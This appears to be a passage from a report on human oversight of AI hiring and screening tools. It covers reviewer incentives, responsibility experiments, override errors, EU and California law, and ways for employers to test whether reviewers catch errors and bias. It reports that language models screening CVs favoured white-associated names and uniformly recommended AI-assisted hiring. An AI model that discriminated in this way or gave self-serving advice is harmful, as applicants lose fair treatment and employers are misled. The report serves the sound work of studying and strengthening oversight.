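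These burdens can discourage people from checking a system as well as from overriding it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models workers who weigh the effort of checking against its benefit to themselves, while their employer judges them by outcomes. In the model, tiny differences in workers' ability to check can lead to sharply different behaviour, and some workers delegate too much and check too little even though they have no bias in favour of the system.

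A much simpler model with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose reading a file takes the recruiter *c* minutes. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed rejection is wrong and *q* the chance that the recruiter spots the error by reading the file. A missed error causes the recruiter trouble worth *L* minutes of work, and an override takes *d* minutes. Reading the file is worthwhile for the recruiter if:

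*pq*(*L* − *d*) > *c*

If five of 80 rejections are errors, *p* is 1/16. Suppose a file takes three minutes to read, a missed error causes 65 minutes of trouble and an override takes no time. A recruiter who spots 80% of errors saves an average of 3.25 minutes of trouble per file, so all the files are worth reading. If the recruiter spots only 70%, the saving falls to 2.84 minutes, which is less than the time it takes to read a file, so none are worth reading.

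If the employer requires a written justification that takes 15 minutes, the better recruiter's saving falls to 2.5 minutes per file, so neither recruiter has a reason to read the files. A heavier workload has a similar effect, because each minute of reading then delays something more urgent. If a wrongful rejection harms the employer as much as losing ten hours of work, the employer would want both recruiters to read every file, but they don't bear that loss. Real recruiters also have professional pride and some sympathy for applicants, so their behaviour would change less abruptly than the formula implies.

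The way an employer describes an AI agent may also affect who feels responsible for its mistakes. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes an experiment led by Emma Wiles of Boston University with managers and executives in HR and finance. Participants had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained errors. Some read that an AI tool had produced the documents, some that an AI team member called Alex-3 had, and some that a human colleague called Alex had. The researchers obtained 813 usable responses.

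Overall, these descriptions made no significant difference. But they did for managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, who made up about 23% of the researchers' initial survey. According to a seminar abstract from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE), calling the AI an employee rather than a tool reduced the errors these managers caught by 16%, increased their requests for additional review by 44%, and shifted perceived accountability from the manager to the AI.

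In an interview in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026), Wiles suggests that these managers felt the work was no longer their job and passed the checking on to someone else. Wiles does not think they simply trusted the AI more. This explanation is plausible, but the result needs replication. If the 23% share also held among those who finished the experiment, the subgroup had fewer than 200 people across the three descriptions. Organisations that put agents on their charts may also differ from others in ways that affect how managers respond.

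People in the experiment were also less willing to ask for help when it was costly. Krass reports that 98% of the control group requested another review when it was free, and 45% when it was not. An employer that charges second opinions to a manager's budget, or treats asking for them as a sign of weakness, should expect far fewer requests.

Wiles recommends that each agent have a named owner who is accountable for its mistakes. That would make it harder to blame the software, but the bank staff in Lee and colleagues' study were already accountable for decisions they could not change. The owner also needs the authority to overrule the agent and enough time to check it.

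### Responsibility when few options remain

Some systems restrict what the person overseeing them can do, so that a tired or distracted person can't choose something dangerous. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects people's sense of responsibility. In the study, 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest as unsafe.

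The experiment comes close to varying the degree of autonomy. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, offering all six actions is level 2, narrowing them to four or two is level 3, and offering one action for the person to accept or refuse is about level 5.

In the first nine situations, people with one available action made the fastest and most accurate decisions, which is unsurprising because the AI always left the correct action available. Accuracy did not differ significantly among people with two, four and six actions, so the restriction improved accuracy only when it left a single action.

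People with only one available action also felt less morally responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among those three groups. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove poor options without reducing felt responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

The last situation complicates this conclusion. The researchers had designed it so that every action led to a crash, and participants rated their responsibility afterwards. People with several actions available therefore felt more responsible than people with only one, for a crash that neither group could have prevented. It seems that having a choice of buttons was enough to make people feel more responsible.

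Faas and colleagues warn that designers might exploit people's sense of responsibility by offering pseudo-choices. A hiring tool, for example, might let a recruiter choose between "approve" and "ask the tool to reconsider" but always return the same verdict. The recruiter could feel responsible for a rejection and take the blame for it without being able to prevent it. An employer should therefore not treat a reviewer's sense of responsibility as evidence that the reviewer has control.

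The study did not test whether people who feel less responsible are less willing to override. Participants could reject all the available actions but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting them could not save the drone. They also had no expertise in oversight and faced no real consequences, so professionals might respond differently.

### When an override is a mistake

Frequent overrides are weak evidence that oversight works unless employers and regulators also know how often the system was wrong, because overriding a correct output is also an error. The same is true of the interruption rate for a coding agent.

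Suppose again that five of the tool's 80 rejections are wrong. One recruiter overrides six rejections, reinstating four of the five wrongly rejected applicants and two who were rightly rejected. A second overrides 20, reinstating all five but also 15 who were rightly rejected.

| | Overrides | Wrongful rejections left | Unsuitable applicants reinstated | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
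| First recruiter | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second recruiter | 20 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The second recruiter catches every wrongful rejection but makes three times as many errors in total as the tool alone. However, a wrongful rejection may be more serious than reinstating an unsuitable applicant, because it denies someone a fair chance at a job, while the reinstatement may only lead to an unnecessary interview. If a wrongful rejection is *k* times as bad, overrides improve the result only when the share that correct a real error is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). For the second recruiter that share is 25%, so their overrides are worthwhile only if *k* is above 3. They do better than the first recruiter only if *k* is above 13.

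Field evidence from hiring suggests that many overrides make results worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who went against the test's recommendations more often than others with similar applicant pools hired workers who left sooner. If managers had mainly overruled the test because they knew something useful about the applicants, their hires should have stayed longer. Managers chose when to make exceptions, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. Length of stay also leaves out much of what makes a good employee. Still, the study is good evidence against assuming that experienced people override well.

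Overrides are most likely to help when the person knows something the system doesn't. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that contextual information the AI lacked improved radiologists' performance, although the AI's predictions did not help them on average.

Besides giving the AI's predictions too little weight, the radiologists treated them as independent of their own information, although the two can overlap. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has a disease, then sees a shadow that makes the odds 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If the AI supplies equally strong, independent evidence, the odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. But if the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, it adds nothing, and the probability stays at 75%. The researchers conclude that, unless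 radiologists can correct these mistakes, each case should usually go to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance.

A worker's private information helps the employer only if the worker uses it as the employer would. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) shows this in a model with a decision-maker, similar to an employer, and a better-informed agent who may have different goals. The decision-maker should delegate only if they would make the same choice as the agent after seeing the agent's information. A recruiter who reinstates an applicant because the career gap was parental leave would probably meet this condition, but one who reinstates an applicant out of friendship would not.

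Employers could ask recruiters who override the tool to note briefly what information it lacked, which would take much less time than a full justification. To judge whether the overrides helped, employers would also need to interview a random sample of the applicants whose rejections recruiters left in place. Otherwise they would learn only about the applicants whom recruiters reinstated and could not tell whether recruiters should have reinstated others.

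## Human oversight in employment decisions

A recruiter who has the authority, ability and willingness to override a screening tool can still correct only the decisions they see. Effective oversight therefore depends partly on what the employer and the software put in front of the reviewer. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

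- Causal power: they can change the outcome.
- Epistemic access: they know enough about the case, the system and the likely results of stepping in.
- Self-control: they can act on their own judgement and keep their attention on the task.
- Fitting intentions: they want what the role requires, and will make the effort to reduce the risk.

In the earlier example, the tool shows the recruiter a shortlist of 20 applicants and hides the other 80, including five it has wrongly rejected. The recruiter is alert and wants to be fair, so the last two conditions hold. But the first two fail for the five wrongly rejected applicants, because the recruiter can only remove names from the shortlist and knows nothing about the people missing from it. The recruiter's oversight may still work well for applicants the tool wrongly included.

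A link to the rejected files would give the recruiter formal access, but with only 20 minutes for four hours' reading, they would learn little about the five. The conditions also affect each other. In the drone experiment, Faas and colleagues found that people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash.

The four conditions describe the reviewer's position and do not predict how many errors the reviewer will catch. Sterz and colleagues accept that some situations require more knowledge or power than others, so an employer still has to find out whether its recruiters have enough. The conditions are most useful for diagnosing problems with oversight. For example, training recruiters to resist automation bias will not help if they can't see the rejected files.

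### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies most hiring software as "high-risk", which places duties on both the software's maker and the employer. The Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III. The employment entry covers recruitment and selection, including targeted job advertising and the filtering of applications. It also covers decisions on terms of work, promotion and dismissal; the allocation of tasks based on people's behaviour or traits; and the monitoring and evaluation of workers. These systems are included because they can appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights at work (Recital 57).

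A tool's purpose determines whether it falls under this entry, so letting a recruiter make the final decision does not exempt it. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters who can review, override or add to its recommendations. The Commission still classes it as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. Its examples of tools for managing workers include a scheduler that gives the best shifts to the highest-rated workers, a tutoring platform that suspends tutors whose scores stay low, and a ride-hailing platform where human oversight exists formally but in practice the algorithm alone sets drivers' pay.

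McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's commentary, explains that human involvement can affect whether software is classed as high-risk only by helping to show that its task is narrow or preparatory, or that it merely improves work a person has already done. Software that schedules interviews or checks a professional licence against an official register can avoid the high-risk category on these grounds. But AKOS's *High risk AI systems*, guidance from a Slovenian regulator, states that a system on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it profiles individuals. Scoring applicants on their personal data is very likely profiling, so the recruiter's tool would be high-risk at all four of its settings. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) support this broad reading, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice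 can settle the question.

Article 14 of the Act tells makers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
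- stop the system safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures to match the system's risks, context of use and level of autonomy. It does not forbid software from rejecting applicants on its own, and it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Its requirement that two people confirm a result applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

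Under Article 26, an employer that deploys a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk. The employer must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work, and tell applicants when the system makes or assists decisions about them. An employer that builds its own agent to sift CVs also takes on the maker's duties, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

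The two articles cover causal power and epistemic access fairly well. They deal with self-control mainly by asking that reviewers stay aware of automation bias, although the "necessary support" in Article 26 could include giving them enough time. Neither article directly addresses intentions, so an employer could train its recruiters and let them override the tool, but still pay them by the number of posts they fill each week.

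### What applies in December 2026

No employer has to comply with Article 14 or 26 yet. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Its preamble cites the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. According to the latest update of European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025), only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it concerned makers' quality management.

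Some tools may remain exempt for much longer, because the duties apply to systems already on the market on the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The preamble extends this to later copies of the same type and model, so a vendor could sell an unchanged 2027 screening tool in 2029 without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Private employers' duties will depend heavily on which software updates count as significant.

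A weaker training duty has applied since February 2025, when the Act began requiring employers to attend to their staff's "AI literacy". The July amendments reduced this to taking measures that support AI literacy, with no guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned software that infers emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and adding a human reviewer does not make such software lawful. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that member states may also keep or adopt laws that protect workers better.

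### When a recommendation counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and the changes to the AI Act do not alter it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision.

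Under the GDPR, an employer can make such an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An employer that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The GDPR also covers simple software that the AI Act does not. For example, code that rejects everyone without a driving licence probably isn't an "AI system", because it follows a rule that a person wrote, but it still makes an automated decision.

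Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, an employer cannot avoid Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, by having somebody click "approve". Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must meaningfully review it. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. It treated the deactivations as automated decisions because Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic.

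The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sent the score to a bank, which refused the loan. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the agency could say that it had only supplied a number and the bank could say that a person had decided, which would leave the applicant without the protection of the rules on automated decisions.

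A recruitment platform that scores applicants for employers could be in SCHUFA's position if employers reject nearly everyone below a certain score. The ruling is less directly relevant to an employer that runs its own tool, where the main question is whether the recruiter's review is genuine. The ruling also does not define how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". A high rate of accepting the tool's recommendations would not alone prove that a recruiter had deferred to it.

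One of California's two sets of rules on automated employment decisions comes from the state's Civil Rights Council. These regulations took effect on 1 October 2025 and apply anti-discrimination law to any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. They do not require human review, but employers must keep the system's data for four years, and a court can consider whether an employer tested the system for bias.

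The state's privacy agency has narrower regulations. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, they must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, pay and dismissal, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will have to give notice beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, offer a way to opt out. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

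| Law | What brings a tool under the law | Does a reviewer who only clicks "approve" take it out? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, employment entry | It is for selecting or managing people | No, and nor does careful review | Duties for employers start on 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | It makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | No, but meaningful review can | In force since 2018 |
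| California civil rights rules | It makes or helps make an employment decision | No, and nor does careful review | In force since October 2025 |
| California privacy rules | It replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | No, but review that meets the three conditions does | In force, with compliance due by 1 January 2027 |

At the "rank" and "recommend" settings, the first and third laws cover the recruiter's tool whatever the recruiter does, and whether the other two also cover it depends on how the recruiter works. At "reject unless stopped", an applicant has very probably received an automated decision if nobody opened their file before the deadline, but may not have if the recruiter read it. The employer therefore needs to know what happened to each file to determine which rules apply.

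### People screening applicants with a biased tool

The law gives human review a good deal of weight, on the assumption that a reviewer with authority and information will correct an unfair recommendation. Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested that assumption in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people recruited online to choose applicants for 16 high- and low-status occupations across 1,526 screening scenarios.

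In each scenario, participants read five CVs and picked three people to interview. Four of the applicants were equally qualified men, two of them white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth was less qualified and was there to disguise the purpose of the study. Names and affinity group memberships indicated race. Participants first chose without AI and then with recommendations from a simulated AI system, which was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased towards one group. The moderate bias imitated the bias that researchers had measured in real models.

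*BiasLab* (2026), which measures language models' leanings on hiring questions, summarises the main result. Without AI, people selected applicants from the different groups at equal rates, but with a biased system they selected the applicants it favoured up to 90% of the time when the bias was most severe. People followed the system whether it favoured white applicants or the others. Some were swayed even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant, which suggests that making reviewers aware of a tool's faults, as Article 14 requires, may not be enough.

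These reviewers had better conditions than many recruiters. They could see every CV, including those the system hadn't recommended, and were free to choose differently. But they had no obvious error to correct. With four equally qualified applicants and three places, any single choice is defensible, and the discrimination shows only across many choices. A recruiter who reviews one file at a time could therefore approve a discriminatory pattern without making any decision that looks wrong.

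Taking an implicit association test helped somewhat. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and those who took it just before screening were up to 13% more likely to select applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job. Because of that timing, employers have little reason to expect the same effect from an annual training day.

The participants were not professional recruiters and had nothing to lose by discriminating. A second experiment, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, partly answers this objection. The researchers gave some of 1,400 professionals AI recommendations on hiring or lending and gave others none. One version of the system was designed to reduce bias and another was not. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the experiment in its TechDispatch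 *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025).

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company stated those interests or only implied them. This is relevant to Sterz and colleagues' fourth condition, because a reviewer who thinks the company wants a certain kind of employee may see nothing to correct. TechDispatch gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much the recommendations influenced the professionals' decisions.

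The bias in these experiments is realistic. *BiasLab* cites earlier work by Wilson and Caliskan in which language models screening CVs favoured white-associated names in 85% of cases and never favoured names associated with Black men over those associated with white men. The models *BiasLab* tested also uniformly preferred AI-assisted hiring, which makes them a poor source of advice on whether to buy an AI hiring tool.

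Both experiments are good evidence against assuming that a reviewer will remove a tool's bias. Neither varied the tool's autonomy, because people always made the final choice. They therefore can't show whether a recruiter would correct more or less bias if the tool sent rejections unless someone stopped it.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, draws a broader conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After surveying 41 policies that call for such oversight, Green makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

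1. Policies let governments use algorithms in sensitive decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. The evidence indicates that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them.
3. The condition therefore gives little protection, but it makes flawed or controversial algorithms look safe enough to use.
4. When something goes wrong, blame falls on the front-line worker and away from the agency that chose the algorithm and the company that built it.

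The third step implies that an oversight rule can harm applicants as well as fail to protect them. This happens if an employer would have refused a biased hiring tool but buys it because "a recruiter always decides". Nobody has measured how often this happens, and an employer might have bought the tool anyway. But the reasoning is easy to find in practice. TechDispatch describes how the makers of IBM's Watson for Oncology relied on doctors to catch unsafe treatment recommendations, although many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge them.

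For the fourth step, TechDispatch uses the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a human operator in this position protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

Green would require institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan. A private employer has no electorate, so the closest equivalent might be approval by a works council or union, but Article 26 of the AI Act gives workers' representatives only a right to information.

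The EDPS paper reaches similar conclusions by listing twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. The table applies each of them to the recruiter's tool.

| Mistaken assumption | How it could fail in hiring |
|---|---|
| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | Applicants arrive with foreign qualifications that the tool can't interpret |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | It gives a career-changer a low score and flags nothing |
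| Automation does not influence human judgement | The recruiter reads a file differently after seeing a score of 31 |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises | The recruiter approves all 80 rejections unread |
| Operators have the authority to decide | A manager discourages reinstatements |
| People and machines work better together | The recruiter overrides good recommendations and accepts bad ones |
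| Operators have suitable ways to override | The software has no way to add someone to the shortlist |
| Explanations improve oversight | A plausible reason makes a wrong score more convincing |
| Oversight makes up for the system's faults | The employer skips testing because a person will check |
| Operators know what to do | Nobody has told the recruiter when to step in |
| Operators are able to do it | The 80 files arrive at the end of a long day |
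| Operators have fitting intentions | The recruiter earns a bonus for filling posts quickly |

The paper supports most of these points with cases, which show that an assumption can fail but not how often. Two of the cases resemble the recruiter's situation. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the classification, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

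In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated demands to repay welfare benefits. Management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed the notices without proper review. They could in theory have overridden the system, and they understood enough to do so, but their incentives discouraged it.

### Reasons to keep human review

One reply to Green is that the AI Act requires a sound system as well as oversight. Article 14 aims oversight particularly at risks that remain after the maker has met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy and the quality of the training data. This answers the third step of the argument in principle, but the other requirements are subject to the same delay. Until December 2027, an employer can cite oversight by its recruiters even if the maker has met none of those requirements.

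Contestability, meaning that people can challenge a decision and get it changed, is perhaps the best reason to keep a person involved. A rejected applicant might write to explain that a two-year gap was parental leave, which neither the tool nor the recruiter knew. Somebody has to read the letter with an open mind and be able to reverse the rejection. This argument supports human review after a challenge more than it supports having a recruiter approve 80 rejections beforehand, and an employer could provide either one without the other.

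Appeals are a weak safeguard by themselves, because applicants rarely learn why they were rejected and may not think it worth asking. If an employer wrongly rejects 50 applicants and one in ten appeals, it will hear from only five, who may be more confident or better advised than the rest. The employer needs another way to find the other 45.

Recruiters may also know local facts that are not in any file, for example that a certain small firm trains its technicians unusually well. The radiology research gives this argument some support, but the study of job tests in 15 firms counts against it. On balance, the case for local knowledge is good when the recruiter can name the missing fact, but poor when they only have a feeling about the applicant.

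Human oversight also allows for accountability, because an applicant, a court or a union can question a person about their reasons, and a person who expects questions may take more care. Green's fourth step is a serious objection, because the recruiter may end up answering for a tool that somebody else chose. TechDispatch recommends that an organisation examine the design of the system, the alerts and the procedures after a failure before it blames whoever was on duty. That would keep a person accountable without making them solely accountable.

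None of these replies shows that review catches errors, and Green does not argue for removing people from decisions. The disagreement is mostly about whether an employer must first show that review works. The current rules generally let an employer assume that a competent reviewer with authority is a safeguard, whereas Green would require evidence. Given the two hiring experiments, Green's position seems better for tools that rank or reject applicants, and employers can adopt it without a new law.

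### What an employer could record

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article for privacy professionals, predicts that regulators will ask organisations for evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system and how they escalate problems. A written oversight policy would not provide much of that. The four conditions suggest more informative records:

| Condition | What to record | Warning sign |
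|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Whether each override took effect and the applicant went on to an interview | Managers quietly reverse reinstatements |
| Epistemic access | Which files the recruiter opened, and what the screen showed | Nobody ever opens a rejected file |
| Self-control | Files per hour, time allowed, and the catch rate for planted errors | The catch rate falls late in the day |
| Fitting intentions | Targets, bonuses, and what happened to people who disagreed | The recruiter's only target is speed |

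Planting errors is still the most direct way to test whether reviewers notice mistakes. Airport security routinely uses this method. TechDispatch describes software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows operators whether they caught each one. In hiring, the same feedback would show recruiters which wrongful rejections they had let through.

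The employer should also have someone read a random sample of the real rejections. If five of the 80 are wrong, a sample of 20 has about a 77% chance of including at least one of them and takes an hour to read. TechDispatch warns that sampling usually happens after decisions have taken effect and leaves everyone outside the sample unprotected. The employer can avoid the first problem by holding the emails until someone has read the sample, and reduce the second by reading all 80 files whenever the sample contains an error.

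Neither method is likely to reveal the kind of bias in the University of Washington experiment, where no single choice looked wrong. To detect it, the employer has to compare selection rates across groups of applicants, both in the tool's recommendations and after the recruiter's review. If the gap is just as wide after review, the recruiter is not correcting it.

One vacancy is not enough to show whether a hiring tool or recruiter is biased. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply, and 12 men and 8 women are shortlisted. The women's selection rate is two-thirds of the men's, below the four-fifths that US regulators use as a rough warning level, but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. If the same rates hold over ten vacancies, with 120 of 500 men and 80 of 500 women shortlisted, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The groups might still differ in qualifications,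 so the employer would need to compare similar applicants before blaming the tool or the recruiter.

Employers in the EU have often hesitated to collect data on ethnicity or disability for such comparisons because the GDPR restricts it. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 now allows deployers to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it doesn't require them to check for bias. Deployers who process the data must follow safeguards, which include deleting it afterwards.

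The comparison also depends on how long the employer keeps its records. A firm that fills ten similar posts in two years could meet the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs and still have deleted most of what it needs. California's four-year requirement would be enough. An EU employer that can't justify keeping applicants' files that long could instead keep anonymous counts for each vacancy of how many people in each group applied, how many the tool recommended and how many the recruiter put through.
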